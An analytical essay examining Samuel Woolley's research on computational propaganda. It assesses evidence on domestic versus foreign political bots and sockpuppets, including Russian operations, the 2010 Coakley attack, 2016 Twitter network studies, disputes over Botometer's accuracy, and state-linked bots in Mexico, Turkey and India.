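# Samuel Woolley on domestic and foreign sources of computational propaganda

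## What Woolley claims, and the Russian operations he sets it against

Samuel Woolley holds an endowed chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh. His books include *The Reality Game* (2020) and *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023), according to Tech Policy Press' biography, *Samuel Woolley*. He gathers most of his evidence by interviewing the people who build and run fake accounts. He argues that Russia is only one of many parties manipulating politics online, and that campaigns, consultants, governments and small groups of citizens do so in their own countries.

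He and his doctoral supervisor, Philip Howard, called the practice computational propaganda. In FRONTLINE's *Sam Woolley*, an interview recorded on March 1, 2018, Woolley defined it as "the use of automation and algorithms in the manipulation of public opinion". Woolley and Howard (2018), in *Computational Propaganda*, used a wider definition that also included social media platforms and the "big data" behind them. The wider definition comes close to covering the ordinary data-driven advertising of a modern campaign, so the choice of definition affects any comparison of domestic and foreign activity.

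A bot is any software that does a task a person would otherwise have to do. Most bots do nonpolitical work, such as indexing web pages, cleaning databases or posting a newspaper's headlines. A political bot is an automated social media account that passes for a person and serves a political end. A sockpuppet is a fake account run by a person. The distinction is blurry in practice. In Democracy Paradox's *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda*, a 2023 podcast interview, Woolley said that bot makers had learned to log on by hand about once a month and post something human, which was enough to fool the platforms' detection systems.

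Loose use of the word "bot" still misleads people. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, many social media users, including President Zelenskyy, said that the internet had become more pleasant, and a story spread that the strikes had knocked out Russia's propaganda bots. A chart of automated traffic from Yandex's network, falling almost to zero, seemed to prove it, but the bots in the chart were mostly web crawlers (Facciani, 2026, *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*). Facciani drew on DiResta (2026, *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*), who found that the evidence did not show the strikes had silenced anyone.

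People who run political bots and sockpuppets often try to make an idea look popular rather than argue for it, hoping that real people, and reporters, will then take it seriously. Woolley calls this "manufacturing consensus." Often the accounts are meant to influence a ranking algorithm. If enough fake accounts push a phrase, the platform lists it as trending and shows it to users who would never have answered a message from a stranger.

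### Three claims about domestic actors

Three claims about domestic actors are easily confused but need different evidence. One well-documented case is enough to show that they use these methods too. Showing that they account for most of the activity requires a count of both domestic and foreign activity, and showing that they get less attention than they deserve requires some judgment of how much harm each does.

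Woolley says plainly and often that domestic actors use computational propaganda. "It was not just the Russians," he told FRONTLINE of the 2016 US election, but also the "alt-right", the far left and "everyone in between". *The Reality Game* repeats the point almost word for word and adds that political campaigns, as well as foreign governments, will take up the newer technology. In an interview published with an extract from the book in The Economist's *Digital disinformation is destroying society but we can fight back*, he went a little further, calling computational propaganda "a core strategy for political campaigns the world over".

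That claim is about how widespread the practice is, not what share of it is domestic. In the same interview Woolley cited Oxford research that had found campaigns by "governments and other groups" in nearly 100 countries, but that figure does not separate operations at home from operations abroad. He does not say there, or in his long interviews of 2018 and 2023, that domestic actors produce most computational propaganda. Time's *Domestic Disinformation is a Growing Menace to America* asserts that "the majority of disinformation is domestic", which is a stronger claim than Woolley's and covers a broader subject, since disinformation includes lies that politicians tell under their own names.

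Woolley's method could hardly show what share of computational propaganda is domestic and what share is foreign. "I don't crunch numbers," he told FRONTLINE. In *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, an admiring review, Park (2026) considers this the book's main limitation. Because Woolley declines to quantify bot activity, Park argues, readers have trouble judging how large these campaigns are compared with organic political movements. They would have the same trouble comparing domestic campaigns with foreign ones.

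Woolley's views on which propaganda gets attention are harder to pin down. In 2018 he complained that worry about Russian tampering in the US election made it easy to forget Ukraine and Mexico, which faced far more sophisticated propaganda than Americans did. But he blamed Russia for much of what happened in Ukraine, and political actors inside Mexico for what happened there, so he was criticizing American self-absorption more than a bias toward foreign sources. In *The Reality Game* he objected that platforms responded seriously only to cases that drew serious media attention. In *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus* (2023), he told Justin Hendrix that whether propaganda had swung a vote was the wrong question, and that researchers would find effects "right away" if they looked at particular groups, such as journalists whom governments harass. That points toward domestic cases, though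 he doesn't say so. The University of Pittsburgh quotes him as saying in 2025 that getting rid of public records and of people who study influence operations is "a kind of censorship by omission", but that remark takes no side between domestic and foreign sources.

Others make the complaint more bluntly than Woolley. In *The Media Has Overcorrected on Foreign Influence*, published a week before the 2020 US election, Wardle (2020) wrote that journalists had gone from doubting Russian interference to seeing it everywhere, "at the expense of domestic threats". Her domestic threats were officials who lie, troublemakers who trick the press into covering false stories, and ordinary people who sincerely believe and repeat outlandish claims. Few of these people need bots, and sincere believers are not propagandists in Woolley's sense, so Wardle's argument does not establish who runs most of the fake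 accounts. The Atlantic's *The Bigger Threat Was Always Domestic* warns that governments that treat disinformation as a national security problem tend to use blunt measures, even internet shutdowns.

### From powerful actors to almost anyone

Woolley looked at domestic propaganda from the start, rather than coming to it through Russia. When he and Howard began their project in 2013, they studied how politicians, governments and militaries used social media to sway voters, bury stories and stop activists from organizing. Their early examples included Mexico and Turkey, where the targets were the countries' own citizens.

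Woolley told FRONTLINE that he and his colleagues had "wrongly assumed" that only powerful political actors would use these tools. He changed his mind over months of fieldwork during the 2016 US campaign, when he kept meeting individuals and small groups who had worked out how to game the platforms for themselves.

By 2023 he was calling this the "democratization of propaganda", a phrase he admits is a bit tongue-in-cheek. Through most of the twentieth century, he told Democracy Paradox, propaganda needed newspapers, radio stations or film studios to reach many people at once, so it belonged to states, corporations and other rich organizations. The internet let anyone publish, which allowed citizens to break news but also to run fifty fake accounts. By then, even people who could not write code could build bots with off-the-shelf tools.

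He also made a bolder claim in that interview. He said small groups often innovate first because no bureaucracy slows them down, and governments end up copying them, as they also copy marketers and public relations firms. His main example is a group of Tea Party activists who ran automated accounts in a Massachusetts election in 2010. This shows a small group using the technique early, but it doesn't show that any government learned from them. In Woolley's own case of Mexico in 2012, powerful actors used sophisticated methods at nearly the same time, so it seems uncertain who developed them first.

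Wide access does not mean equal power, as Park points out in summarizing the book. Woolley noted in 2023 that Elon Musk's decision to charge for access to Twitter's programming interface, which outside software uses to read and post, was giving some of the advantage back to people with money.

### MH17 and Ukraine

Woolley still takes Russian operations seriously. In 2018 he called Ukraine "probably the most advanced case of computational propaganda in the world" and said that Russia had used the country as a testing site.

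His chief example begins in July 2014, when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. According to Woolley, Russia used bots and what he calls "human armies" of commenters to spread 10 or 20 different explanations of the disaster. The aim was to make people doubt that anyone could know what had happened, rather than to convince them of any one explanation. The effort reached well beyond Ukraine. An editor at The Guardian wrote to readers about a flood of pro-Kremlin comments beneath the paper's articles. Woolley was in Central and Eastern Europe around that time, and self-described anarchist hackers who had spent time in Ukraine told him that the manipulation around Crimea was on an extraordinary scale.

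Woolley said this in testimony, without giving counts. He also acknowledged that counting is hard, because an operator in St Petersburg can route his connection through a private network and appear to be in Pensacola, Florida. Foreign propaganda can therefore pass for domestic, and a low count of Russian accounts may only mean that the Russians hid well.

### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company, ran the operation that made Russian interference famous. Its employees posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 election. *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023), a case study of the agency, classes it as a private enterprise. In *The Reality Game*, Woolley describes how its staff set up pages on both sides of American quarrels, including pages for Black Lives Matter and Blue Lives Matter, and for Muslims and Christians, then let real users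 join and make them grow. He wrote that the Russians cared as much about setting Americans against one another as about fooling them.

According to the 2019 report of Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, Facebook identified 470 accounts controlled by the agency, which had published 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017 and reached as many as 126 million people. "Reached" means only that a post may have appeared in someone's feed. Twitter found 3,814 accounts. MediaWell's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* describes the agency's workers liking and sharing one another's posts, with accounts posing as Ohioans promoting accounts posing as Michiganders. It also notes that when one of the agency's accounts promoted in-person anti-immigration protests, hardly anyone came.

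Gregory Eady and colleagues came closer to measuring actual exposure in a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*. They surveyed the same Americans more than once during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to what had appeared in each person's Twitter feed. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures to the Russian accounts, and the exposures were mainly among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

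They also found that posts from domestic news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones in these feeds. This is about as close as anyone has come to comparing foreign and domestic influence directly, but it gives Woolley only limited support. It compares Russian posts with ordinary news and open politics, and leaves out the domestic bots and sockpuppets he studies. It also covers only one platform in one election, and the results could differ on Facebook, where the agency had its largest audience.

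### Storm-1516 and the 2026 midterms

Russian operators have since changed their methods. Researchers now watch the Storm-1516 campaign most closely. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two professors at Clemson University, say they were the first to identify it. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that several sources attribute it to Russian state actors and that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. It is less certain who funds and directs the campaign. Press reports have accused a suspected Russian military intelligence officer of financing and coordinating it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, corroborated the links but could not confirm his direct involvement.

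PolitiFact counts at least five falsehoods around the 2024 US election that researchers trace to Storm-1516. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) also lists the network's attempts to interfere in the 2025 Moldovan and German elections.

Earlier research had looked for changes in votes and attitudes from such campaigns and found none. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) asked instead whether the Russians could change what people talk about. They studied narrative laundering, in which operators invent a story and place it online, influencers spread it to communities likely to welcome it, and real people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

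The team followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's extravagance over about a year and a half. The stories were easy to track because each contained an unusual word. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story of his wife's million-dollar jewelry purchase, and nobody could repeat that story without the word "Cartier." The researchers measured what share of all X posts naming Zelenskyy also contained the unusual word, before and after each story appeared. Linvill explained in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026) that the false story made up on average about 8 percent of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release.

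That is a large effect for a fabricated story, though a keyword count also includes people who are mocking or debunking it. The result fits well with Woolley's view that researchers should stop looking for changed votes. It also makes the line between foreign and domestic harder to draw, because in the last stage of laundering, real people post what they believe. An American who shares the Cartier story is spreading something Russians made up, so any estimate of the "domestic share" depends on whether researchers count him as a domestic or a foreign source.

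Russia ran influence operations again before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) described invented claims about Democratic candidates, AI-altered videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news outlets. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) notes that two of the officials who spoke publicly about the campaign, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, are Democrats, but outside researchers gave much the same account. The Associated Press, in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), found videos that misused real people's names and photographs to smear two Democratic Senate candidates. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate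 candidates* (2026) attributes false claims about three Democratic Senate candidates to the Russian operation Storm-1516.

Russian operators were also using an army of bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) identifies the campaign as Matryoshka, a separate operation from Storm-1516. This is manufactured consensus in Woolley's sense, produced by a foreign state with old-fashioned bots. It also makes view counts, the most obvious measure of how many Americans watched the videos, unreliable.

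## Bots in American campaigns, 2010 and 2016

### The attack on Martha Coakley

Americans were using automated accounts against one another years before the Internet Research Agency took an interest in their elections. In January 2010, Democrat Martha Coakley and Republican Scott Brown ran in a Massachusetts special election for Ted Kennedy's old Senate seat. Four days before the vote, someone opened nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes, with names such as "CoakleyCatholic" and "CoakleyAgainstU", and registered a website the same day. The site used out-of-context clips of a Coakley speech to claim falsely that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms.

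Metaxas and Mustafaraj, two computer scientists at Wellesley College, happened to be collecting every tweet that named either candidate. In *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* (2010), they used the race to argue that search engines were putting lies and rumors about politicians on the first page of results. They discussed the attack again in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017).

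The nine accounts were new and had no followers, so nobody would have seen an ordinary tweet from them. The operator instead sent 929 replies, each with a link to the website, to 573 users in 138 minutes. Of these users, 96 percent had tweeted about the race in the four hours between the creation of the accounts and the first message, so the operator had evidently looked for people who already cared about it. A quarter of the recipients, 143 people, retweeted the message. Mustafaraj and Metaxas added up the followers of those 143 and estimated an audience of 61,732, though many of those followers may never have seen the message. Twitter noticed the repetition and suspended all nine accounts.

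In 2023 Woolley told Hendrix that Tea Party activists had built "several hundred bot campaigns" against Coakley, so that hundreds of people suddenly seemed to be calling her anti-Catholic. The Wellesley researchers counted only nine accounts. Hundreds of people in their study received the messages or passed them on, but those were mostly real users. The smaller figure arguably makes the case more striking, since nine accounts got 143 people to spread their messages in little more than two hours, but it also makes the case a poor example of a fake crowd.

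Sources also differ on who was responsible. Woolley told Democracy Paradox that it was a Tea Party group based in Iowa. Wellesley Magazine's *Truth in the Age of Twitter* names the American Future Fund, a conservative group in Iowa, as the creator of the nine accounts, while Science News called the source anonymous. If Wellesley Magazine is right, the attack was domestic, but it came from an established political organization working in another state's election rather than from ordinary citizens finding a voice. Brown won, but nobody knows whether the tweets helped him.

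### From false traffic to news coverage

Woolley uses the Coakley case to illustrate manufacturing consensus, which he describes as a three-step process. Operators create false traffic around a claim, a ranking system counts that traffic as genuine popularity, and journalists who look for stories in trending lists then report the claim. He calls this last step information laundering.

The second step worked differently in Massachusetts than it usually does in Woolley's account. The messages had no hashtags to group them under a topic. The ranking system that mattered was Google's, which in December 2009 had begun placing fresh tweets near the top of search results. Partisans could therefore keep repeating a message and be fairly sure that Google would always find a recent copy. Someone who searched for Coakley's name might then see an attack on her by a person with no standing.

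The Wellesley researchers tested the feature and found that Google filtered out accounts that behaved like spammers, but still showed retweets of the same spam by ordinary users. The 143 people who retweeted the Coakley messages could therefore have gotten them past Google's filter, as well as to their own followers. However, the Coakley search results that Mustafaraj and Metaxas published are from January 12, three days before the nine accounts existed. They show that attacks on her were reaching Google's front page, but other people had written those attacks. Google withdrew the feature for some years, then brought back a safer version that showed a politician's own tweets instead of strangers' tweets about the politician.

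The evidence for the third step is weaker. Woolley says that news organizations picked up the anti-Catholic claim. Mustafaraj and Metaxas name only one journalist, John Carney, then at CNBC. He retweeted a message from the attack but removed the link and added "Wow! Political Tweetbots!", so his followers learned of the accusation and the use of bots at the same time.

Woolley told Hendrix that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, bots and sockpuppets pushed the lie that David Hogg, a student who survived it, was a "crisis actor". The claim reached the top of YouTube's trending list, and several news outlets then reported on it. Woolley did not say who ran the accounts.

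The people who run these bots hope for news coverage. Woolley told FRONTLINE that an American who had worked for several political campaigns said his side would drive so much traffic around an issue that the media "can't resist covering it". When the Anti-Defamation League listed the cartoon character Pepe the Frog as a hate symbol, many in the alt-right counted it as a victory because it introduced the frog to people who had never heard of it. This is good evidence of what the operators want, but it is harder to establish that reporters would have ignored the same subjects without the bots.

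### Fieldwork in the 2016 campaign

Woolley's main evidence about American campaigns comes from the 2016 presidential race. Woolley and Guilbeault (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America*, combined interviews with an analysis of Twitter data. The fieldwork ran from February 2016 until a few weeks after the November election and included knocking on doors for Bernie Sanders in New York and calling voters for Hillary Clinton in Detroit. Staff at Donald Trump's headquarters twice turned the research team away, so it learned about his campaign from correspondence, rallies and people such as "Cassidy", a strategist who did contract work for Trump.

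The informants included bot makers, digital strategists, security consultants, campaign staff and party officials. The most useful of them was "Jane", who had worked on several prominent campaigns and was then employed by the Republican National Committee. Asked whether she had seen campaigns use social media bots, she answered, "Yes, absolutely. It's a common tactic," and said both presidential campaigns and those "lower down the ladder" used them. But she considered it a waste of money, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes". She also pointed out that bots were legal. Another well-placed party figure told Woolley that campaigns had used bots since 2010 to make candidates look popular, and that he considered this a nonissue.

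Jane is believable because she had no obvious reason to invent a practice that reflected badly on her own party. Still, she was describing the campaigns she knew, and "common" could mean a tenth of them or nearly all. Her remark about likes and retweets suggests that she meant bots that inflate a candidate's numbers, which is milder than the attack on Coakley. Woolley told Hendrix that his sources bragged a good deal and that he had to separate their biases from what had happened. Interviews like these show that insiders knew of the practice and that some regarded it as routine, but not how many campaigns did it.

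In April 2016, Patrick Ruffini, a conservative strategist who had been webmaster of the 2004 Bush campaign, published a spreadsheet of nearly 500 accounts that he believed were automated. The accounts attacked Ted Cruz, Trump's rival for the Republican nomination. They told people who had received Cruz's automated phone calls to report him to the Federal Communications Commission, and hundreds used exactly the same words. According to Ruffini, the accounts had posted about 400,000 messages about Trump in a month and had retweeted Trump's social media director, Dan Scavino, nearly 15,000 times. Many of them vanished or went quiet soon after he published the list.

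Hundreds of accounts posting an identical complaint about an obscure point of campaign law are very unlikely to be independent citizens, but it is unclear who paid for them. They posted nearly 2 million tweets in total that month, so about four-fifths had nothing to do with Trump. Most had no followers, and they also sent out advertisements. One posted Russian memes and offers of fake followers. This looks like a commercial botnet, which a campaign, a consultant or a rich supporter could have rented. Ruffini saw "a very conscious strategy" to delegitimize Trump's opponents, but he did not show whose strategy it was.

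### Seventeen million tweets

In the second half of the paper, Woolley and Guilbeault examine whether bots reached influential positions in political talk on Twitter. They collected about 17 million tweets by nearly 1.8 million users from November 1 to 11, 2016, using hashtags associated with Trump, Clinton or neither.

Woolley and Guilbeault separated bots from people with BotOrNot, a program from Indiana University that its makers later renamed Botometer. The same Indiana group had built Truthy, an earlier system for tracking political talk on Twitter, after the Wellesley discovery in the Coakley case. BotOrNot compares more than 1,000 features of an account, such as how often it posts, whom it follows and what parts of speech it uses, with those of accounts already labelled human or bot. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and they counted every account above 0.5 as a bot.

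Woolley and Guilbeault could score only 157,504 users with BotOrNot, fewer than 9 percent of the total, because the other accounts no longer existed or did not allow access to their data. The program classified 15,805 of these users, about 10 percent, as bots. This figure could be too low, since Twitter had probably deleted many of the most blatant bots before the researchers ran the program. It could also be too high, since they acknowledge that BotOrNot often mistook the accounts of organizations, and accounts like Barack Obama's, for bots.

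Next they drew a network that connected two accounts if each had retweeted the other. Its largest connected part contained 38,306 accounts, including 3,517 suspected bots. They looked for its center using k-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes accounts with fewer than *k* connections until every remaining account has at least *k* connections to the others that remain. Nearly a third of the bots were in cores where *k* was 10 or more, so each of these had exchanged retweets with at least 10 other well-connected accounts.

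Their other measure, betweenness, shows how far an account acts as a bridge. It counts how many of the shortest retweet chains between every pair of accounts run through that account. Some 204 bots scored above the average for all users. Woolley and Guilbeault give no matching number for humans, so it's hard to say whether bots were better or worse than people at connecting parts of the network.

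In this part of the analysis, 15,904 humans retweeted 695 of the suspected bots, but only 122 of those bots were retweeted by more than one person. The other 15,000 or so accounts labelled as bots do not appear in this retweet network. Four of the five most retweeted suspected bots had openly pro-Trump names, and one was @TeamTrump. That sounds like an account that a campaign runs openly, a kind that BotOrNot tended to misclassify. If so, some of the apparent influence of bots was ordinary campaigning.

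Finally, Woolley and Guilbeault looked for botnets. They kept only the suspected bots, linked those that had retweeted each other, and took the largest connected group for each candidate's hashtags, which had 944 accounts for Trump and 264 for Clinton. For each group they calculated transitivity, which is the share of cases in which two accounts linked to the same third account are also linked to each other. The scores were almost the same, 0.01 for Trump and 0.009 for Clinton. But chance alone produces different scores in networks of different sizes, so they also compared each group with 1,000 random networks that had the same number of accounts and links. The random versions of the Trump network averaged 0.004, well below the real one. More than half of the random Clinton networks scored higher than the real one. Woolley and Guilbeault concluded that the pro-Trump bots showed signs of coordination,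 but that the links among the Clinton bots might be accidental.

This comparison is limited evidence because people cluster too. They tend to meet the friends of their friends, and a few hundred Trump enthusiasts who liked retweeting one another would also be more clustered than a random network. A comparison with groups of human Trump supporters would have been a better test. "Botnet" here means only that the accounts had retweeted each other, and the method does not show that they had a common owner.

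### Who ran the bots

Woolley and Guilbeault acknowledge that it is "unknown exactly who is responsible" for the bots, and list Russian hackers, rogue campaigners, everyday citizens or some combination of them as possible sources. Earlier in the same paper, though, they guess that ordinary citizens' bots were the biggest source of propaganda, falsehoods and attacks in the campaign. They offer no count to support this, and their network data could not provide one, because bots rented by a consultant, written by a fan or run from St Petersburg can all look the same in a map of retweets.

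If the guess is right, it supports Woolley's view that much of the manipulation was domestic. But it would also mean that most of the blame lies with supporters acting on their own, in line with his idea of the democratization of propaganda, and less with the campaigns and consultants Jane described. Both accounts can be true, since professionals may have done it often and amateurs even more often, but the two problems would need quite different remedies.

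An account's apparent location doesn't establish whether its users are foreign or American. Many of the accounts that spread Pizzagate, a false story linking Clinton's campaign to a child abuse ring, appeared to be in Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Vietnam. They might have belonged to foreign propagandists, or Americans might have rented them from foreign sellers.

Attribution has improved since 2016, but the best examples, such as Storm-1516, concern foreign operations. An agency like VIGINUM, which looks for foreign interference, would have no reason to pursue Ruffini's 500 accounts once it suspected that their owner was American. A list of exposed operations may therefore contain too many foreign ones because more investigators are looking for them. This fits Woolley's complaint about attention, but it isn't evidence about the domestic operations that nobody has exposed.

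### The dispute over bot detection

Other researchers doubt that programs like BotOrNot can count bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran 4,134 accounts through Botometer every day for three months in 2019. The accounts were either easy for a person to classify, such as those of politicians and self-declared bots, or already labelled by Botometer's makers. They then simulated a population in which 15 percent of accounts were bots. With a cutoff of 0.76, much stricter than Woolley and Guilbeault's, 41 percent of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80 percent of the bots.

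Because humans greatly outnumber bots, misjudging even a small share of humans produces many false positives. Suppose 15,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and the program catches a fifth of them, or 3,000. If it also misjudges about 2,100 of the 85,000 humans, or 2.5 percent, humans make up 41 percent of the accounts it flags. The scores also varied over time. More than a quarter of the self-declared bots in one group crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once in the three months, so an account's classification could depend on the day.

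These figures do not apply directly to the 2017 paper, which used an earlier version of Botometer. The program also performed much better when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used it to distinguish American politicians from mostly English-language bots. But a test in Gallwitz and Kreil's *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) closely resembles Woolley and Guilbeault's procedure. In April 2018, with the same cutoff of 0.5, Botometer classed 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later, it misclassified only 0.4 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's makers had added those accounts to its training examples in the meantime.

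They also argue that counting bots in this way is circular. A sensible program calls an account a bot if

*p*(bot) × *p*(features | bot) > (1 − *p*(bot)) × *p*(features | human).

Here *p*(bot) is the share of bots in the population, which is the number the researcher is trying to find. If an account's features are three times as common among bots as among humans, it is probably a bot when half of all accounts are bots, but probably a person when 15 percent are. Choosing a cutoff amounts to choosing *p*(bot), and Gallwitz and Kreil say that Botometer's ordinary score assumes it is about half.

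They then examined flagged accounts by hand, including 109 followers of German political parties and 121 accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, and found no malicious bots. Five of the vaccine accounts used some harmless automation. Others belonged to doctors, academics and public health officials. Some people had apparently been labelled bots because they retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, which contained the word "vaccinations".

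Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that they have yet to see one credible malicious social bot. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, object that this condemns a whole field on the evidence of a single detector. They add that politicians' accounts, which staff often run, are unrepresentative, and that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled some partly automated accounts as human although many detectors define any partly automated account as a bot. Two of the six critics, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped develop Botometer and so are defending their own work, but the six also concede that bot research suffers from biases and hyped results. The definition they cite is awkward for Woolley, because a count of bots that includes a doctor who schedules her tweets is a poor measure of propaganda.

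The figure of 15,805 bots and the network positions calculated from it are therefore very weak evidence. Two other cases provide better evidence because they do not depend on Botometer. Metaxas and Mustafaraj identified the nine Coakley accounts from their timing and their repeated link, and hundreds of the accounts in the Cruz attack were identifiable because they posted the same sentence. These cases also suggest that Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion is too broad.

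Woolley told FRONTLINE in 2018 that complaints about his team's methods were "probably correct in some ways", because the researchers were starting out and did not know the best way to capture the data. He said he had invited the social media companies to help design a better method, but they never did, and none had shared data with his team. The team studied Twitter largely because it could get data there, and he worried that anything a company handed over after the event might be scrubbed. These limits are a fair excuse for the weak estimate, but the estimate is still weak.

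### Votes, groups and news coverage

Woolley and Guilbeault ended their paper by raising the possibility that bots "were a key player" in allowing social media to influence the election in Trump's favor. Their data could not establish this, for the reason Jane had given. By 2023 Woolley said such questions were unanswerable, because anonymous operators hide their tracks and nobody can follow one strand of propaganda across the whole internet. He preferred to ask whom the bots help, such as extremists or people trying to drive a journalist offline or rig an online poll. He credits Kate Starbird, who studied online rumors at the University of Washington, with the idea of studying these second-order effects.

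"Unanswerable" is too strong a word for the question of whether such campaigns change votes, since Eady and colleagues linked what individual Americans saw from Russian accounts to how they voted and found no meaningful relationship. But Woolley has a good case for also looking at news and conversation, where effects may be easier to find. Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured one such effect by tracking rare words from fabricated Russian stories through posts about Zelenskyy. The same technique should work on a domestic campaign if its operators leave something equally distinctive, as Coakley's attackers did by putting the same link in all 929 of their tweets.

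## Governments and ruling parties that target their own citizens

### Mexico

On September 26, 2014, 43 students from a teachers' college in Ayotzinapa, Mexico, disappeared. On November 7, the attorney general ended a press conference about the case by remarking "Ya me cansé" ("I'm tired"). Angry Mexicans turned the remark into the hashtag #YaMeCanse and used it in more than 2 million tweets over the next month. Other accounts then began posting the hashtag over and over, which made it hard for protesters to find one another's messages. The protesters switched to #YaMeCanse2, but spam appeared there too, and they eventually reached #YaMeCanse25.

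Woolley told FRONTLINE that the government and other powerful actors, including cartels, used the hashtag to monitor, drown out and scare activists. He had interviewed journalists who left Mexico after similar online attacks. Strangers had started following them in the street and knocking on their doors. These journalists are good witnesses to what happened to them, but they would not necessarily know who was behind it, and cartels have their own reasons to frighten reporters.

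Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *On the influence of social bots in online protests*, looked for bots among 28,159 accounts that had used the first five versions of the hashtag. They used BotOrNot, the program that Woolley and Guilbeault applied to the 2016 US election. Its makers had trained it on English, so its language scores were useless for Spanish tweets. Based only on the timing of posts, it rated 4 or 5 percent of the accounts as likely bots. Twitter had already deleted another 10 to 14 percent, and the researchers suspected that many of those were bots too.

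They concluded that bots "played a critical role" in disrupting the protest online, but their numbers don't establish that. They counted accounts but did not measure how much each one posted, and they left it to later work to determine whether surges of bot activity drove people from one hashtag to the next. The protesters' behavior is better evidence, because people would hardly abandon a popular hashtag again and again unless it had become unusable.

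It is less clear who sent the spam. In 2015 the researcher Erin Gallagher put the number of automated accounts attacking protesters and government critics at more than 75,000, according to VICE's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent*. Mexicans called them Peñabots, after President Enrique Peña Nieto, because they had first appeared during his 2012 election campaign. But Gallagher said it was hard to link his administration directly to the bots, as Motherboard's *The Protest Mexico's Pro-Government Twitter Bots Couldn't Silence* reports. The bots plainly served the government's interests, but it is an inference that anyone in the government ordered or paid for them.

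Woolley's account of the 2012 election needs correcting. He told FRONTLINE that "the Mexican government" had hired Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian hacker, to manipulate the public through social media. But in Bloomberg Businessweek's "How to Hack an Election", published on March 31, 2016, Sepúlveda said he had worked to elect Peña Nieto. Peña Nieto's party, the PRI, had by then been in opposition for 12 years, according to LatinNews' *MEXICO* (2016).

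Sepúlveda said that J.J. Rendón, a Venezuelan political consultant based in Miami, hired him. According to Adams's *Political consultant, JJ Rendon denies involvement in Mexican hacking allegations*, Sepúlveda also claimed that, for $600,000, his team broke into the main left-wing candidate's computer network, stole rivals' plans and speeches, and used thousands of fake profiles and Twitter bots to manipulate trends.

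Rendón told Adams that the story was "fantasy" and that Sepúlveda was never part of his team. The Mexican government denied any relationship with either man. Rendón refused to say whether Peña Nieto's campaign had been his client, but he acknowledged once hiring Sepúlveda to work on his office's website. Bloomberg had seen emails, screenshots and computer code that seemed to support some of the claims, but could not verify others. Sepúlveda, who was serving 10 years in a Colombian prison for offenses including espionage and using malicious software, said he had destroyed his records on orders. He evidently had the skills, but the public evidence that he used them for Peña Nieto is incomplete.

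If he was telling the truth, a Mexican party attacked its Mexican rivals using a Colombian who worked for a Venezuelan in Florida. That would be domestic propaganda, but an investigator who traced the fake accounts to the people running them would have found only foreigners.

### Turkey

Woolley traveled to Turkey several times because early press reports described President Recep Tayyip Erdogan and his party as openly using an army of bots. He told FRONTLINE that he interviewed two people there whom others had identified to him as the main bot builders, one for Erdogan's party and one for the opposition. He got the impression that people in Turkish politics considered bots, and even falsehoods, a legitimate way to control the conversation. Some of the propaganda attacked the Kurdish minority.

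Both the Turkish government and its opponents had bots. Woolley said that during the online attacks, the government was also arresting prominent members of opposition parties, as well as journalists who spoke out on social media. He saw the combination of online attacks and arrests as an increasingly authoritarian way of controlling the public.

This case has the weakest evidence of the three. Woolley relied on other people's word for who his two informants were, and in the interview he did not say how many accounts were involved or give an example of a message. Nor did he show that the people who ordered the arrests also directed the bots. *The Global Organization of Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (2018), by Samantha Bradshaw and Woolley's former supervisor, Philip Howard, also found evidence of state-sponsored trolling in Turkey, but it drew largely on news reports and other published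 material, possibly including the reports that led Woolley to go there.

### India

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) of Prime Minister Narendra Modi relies much more on people than on bots. Woolley told Hendrix about its "IT yoddhas", or warriors, many of them volunteers, who use racks of cell phones to post in WhatsApp groups. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company cannot read them to find the false ones, and it restricted forwarding after rumors about child kidnappers led to lynchings in 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that from January 2019 users could forward a message to only five chats at a time, and from April 2020 to only one if the message had already spread widely.

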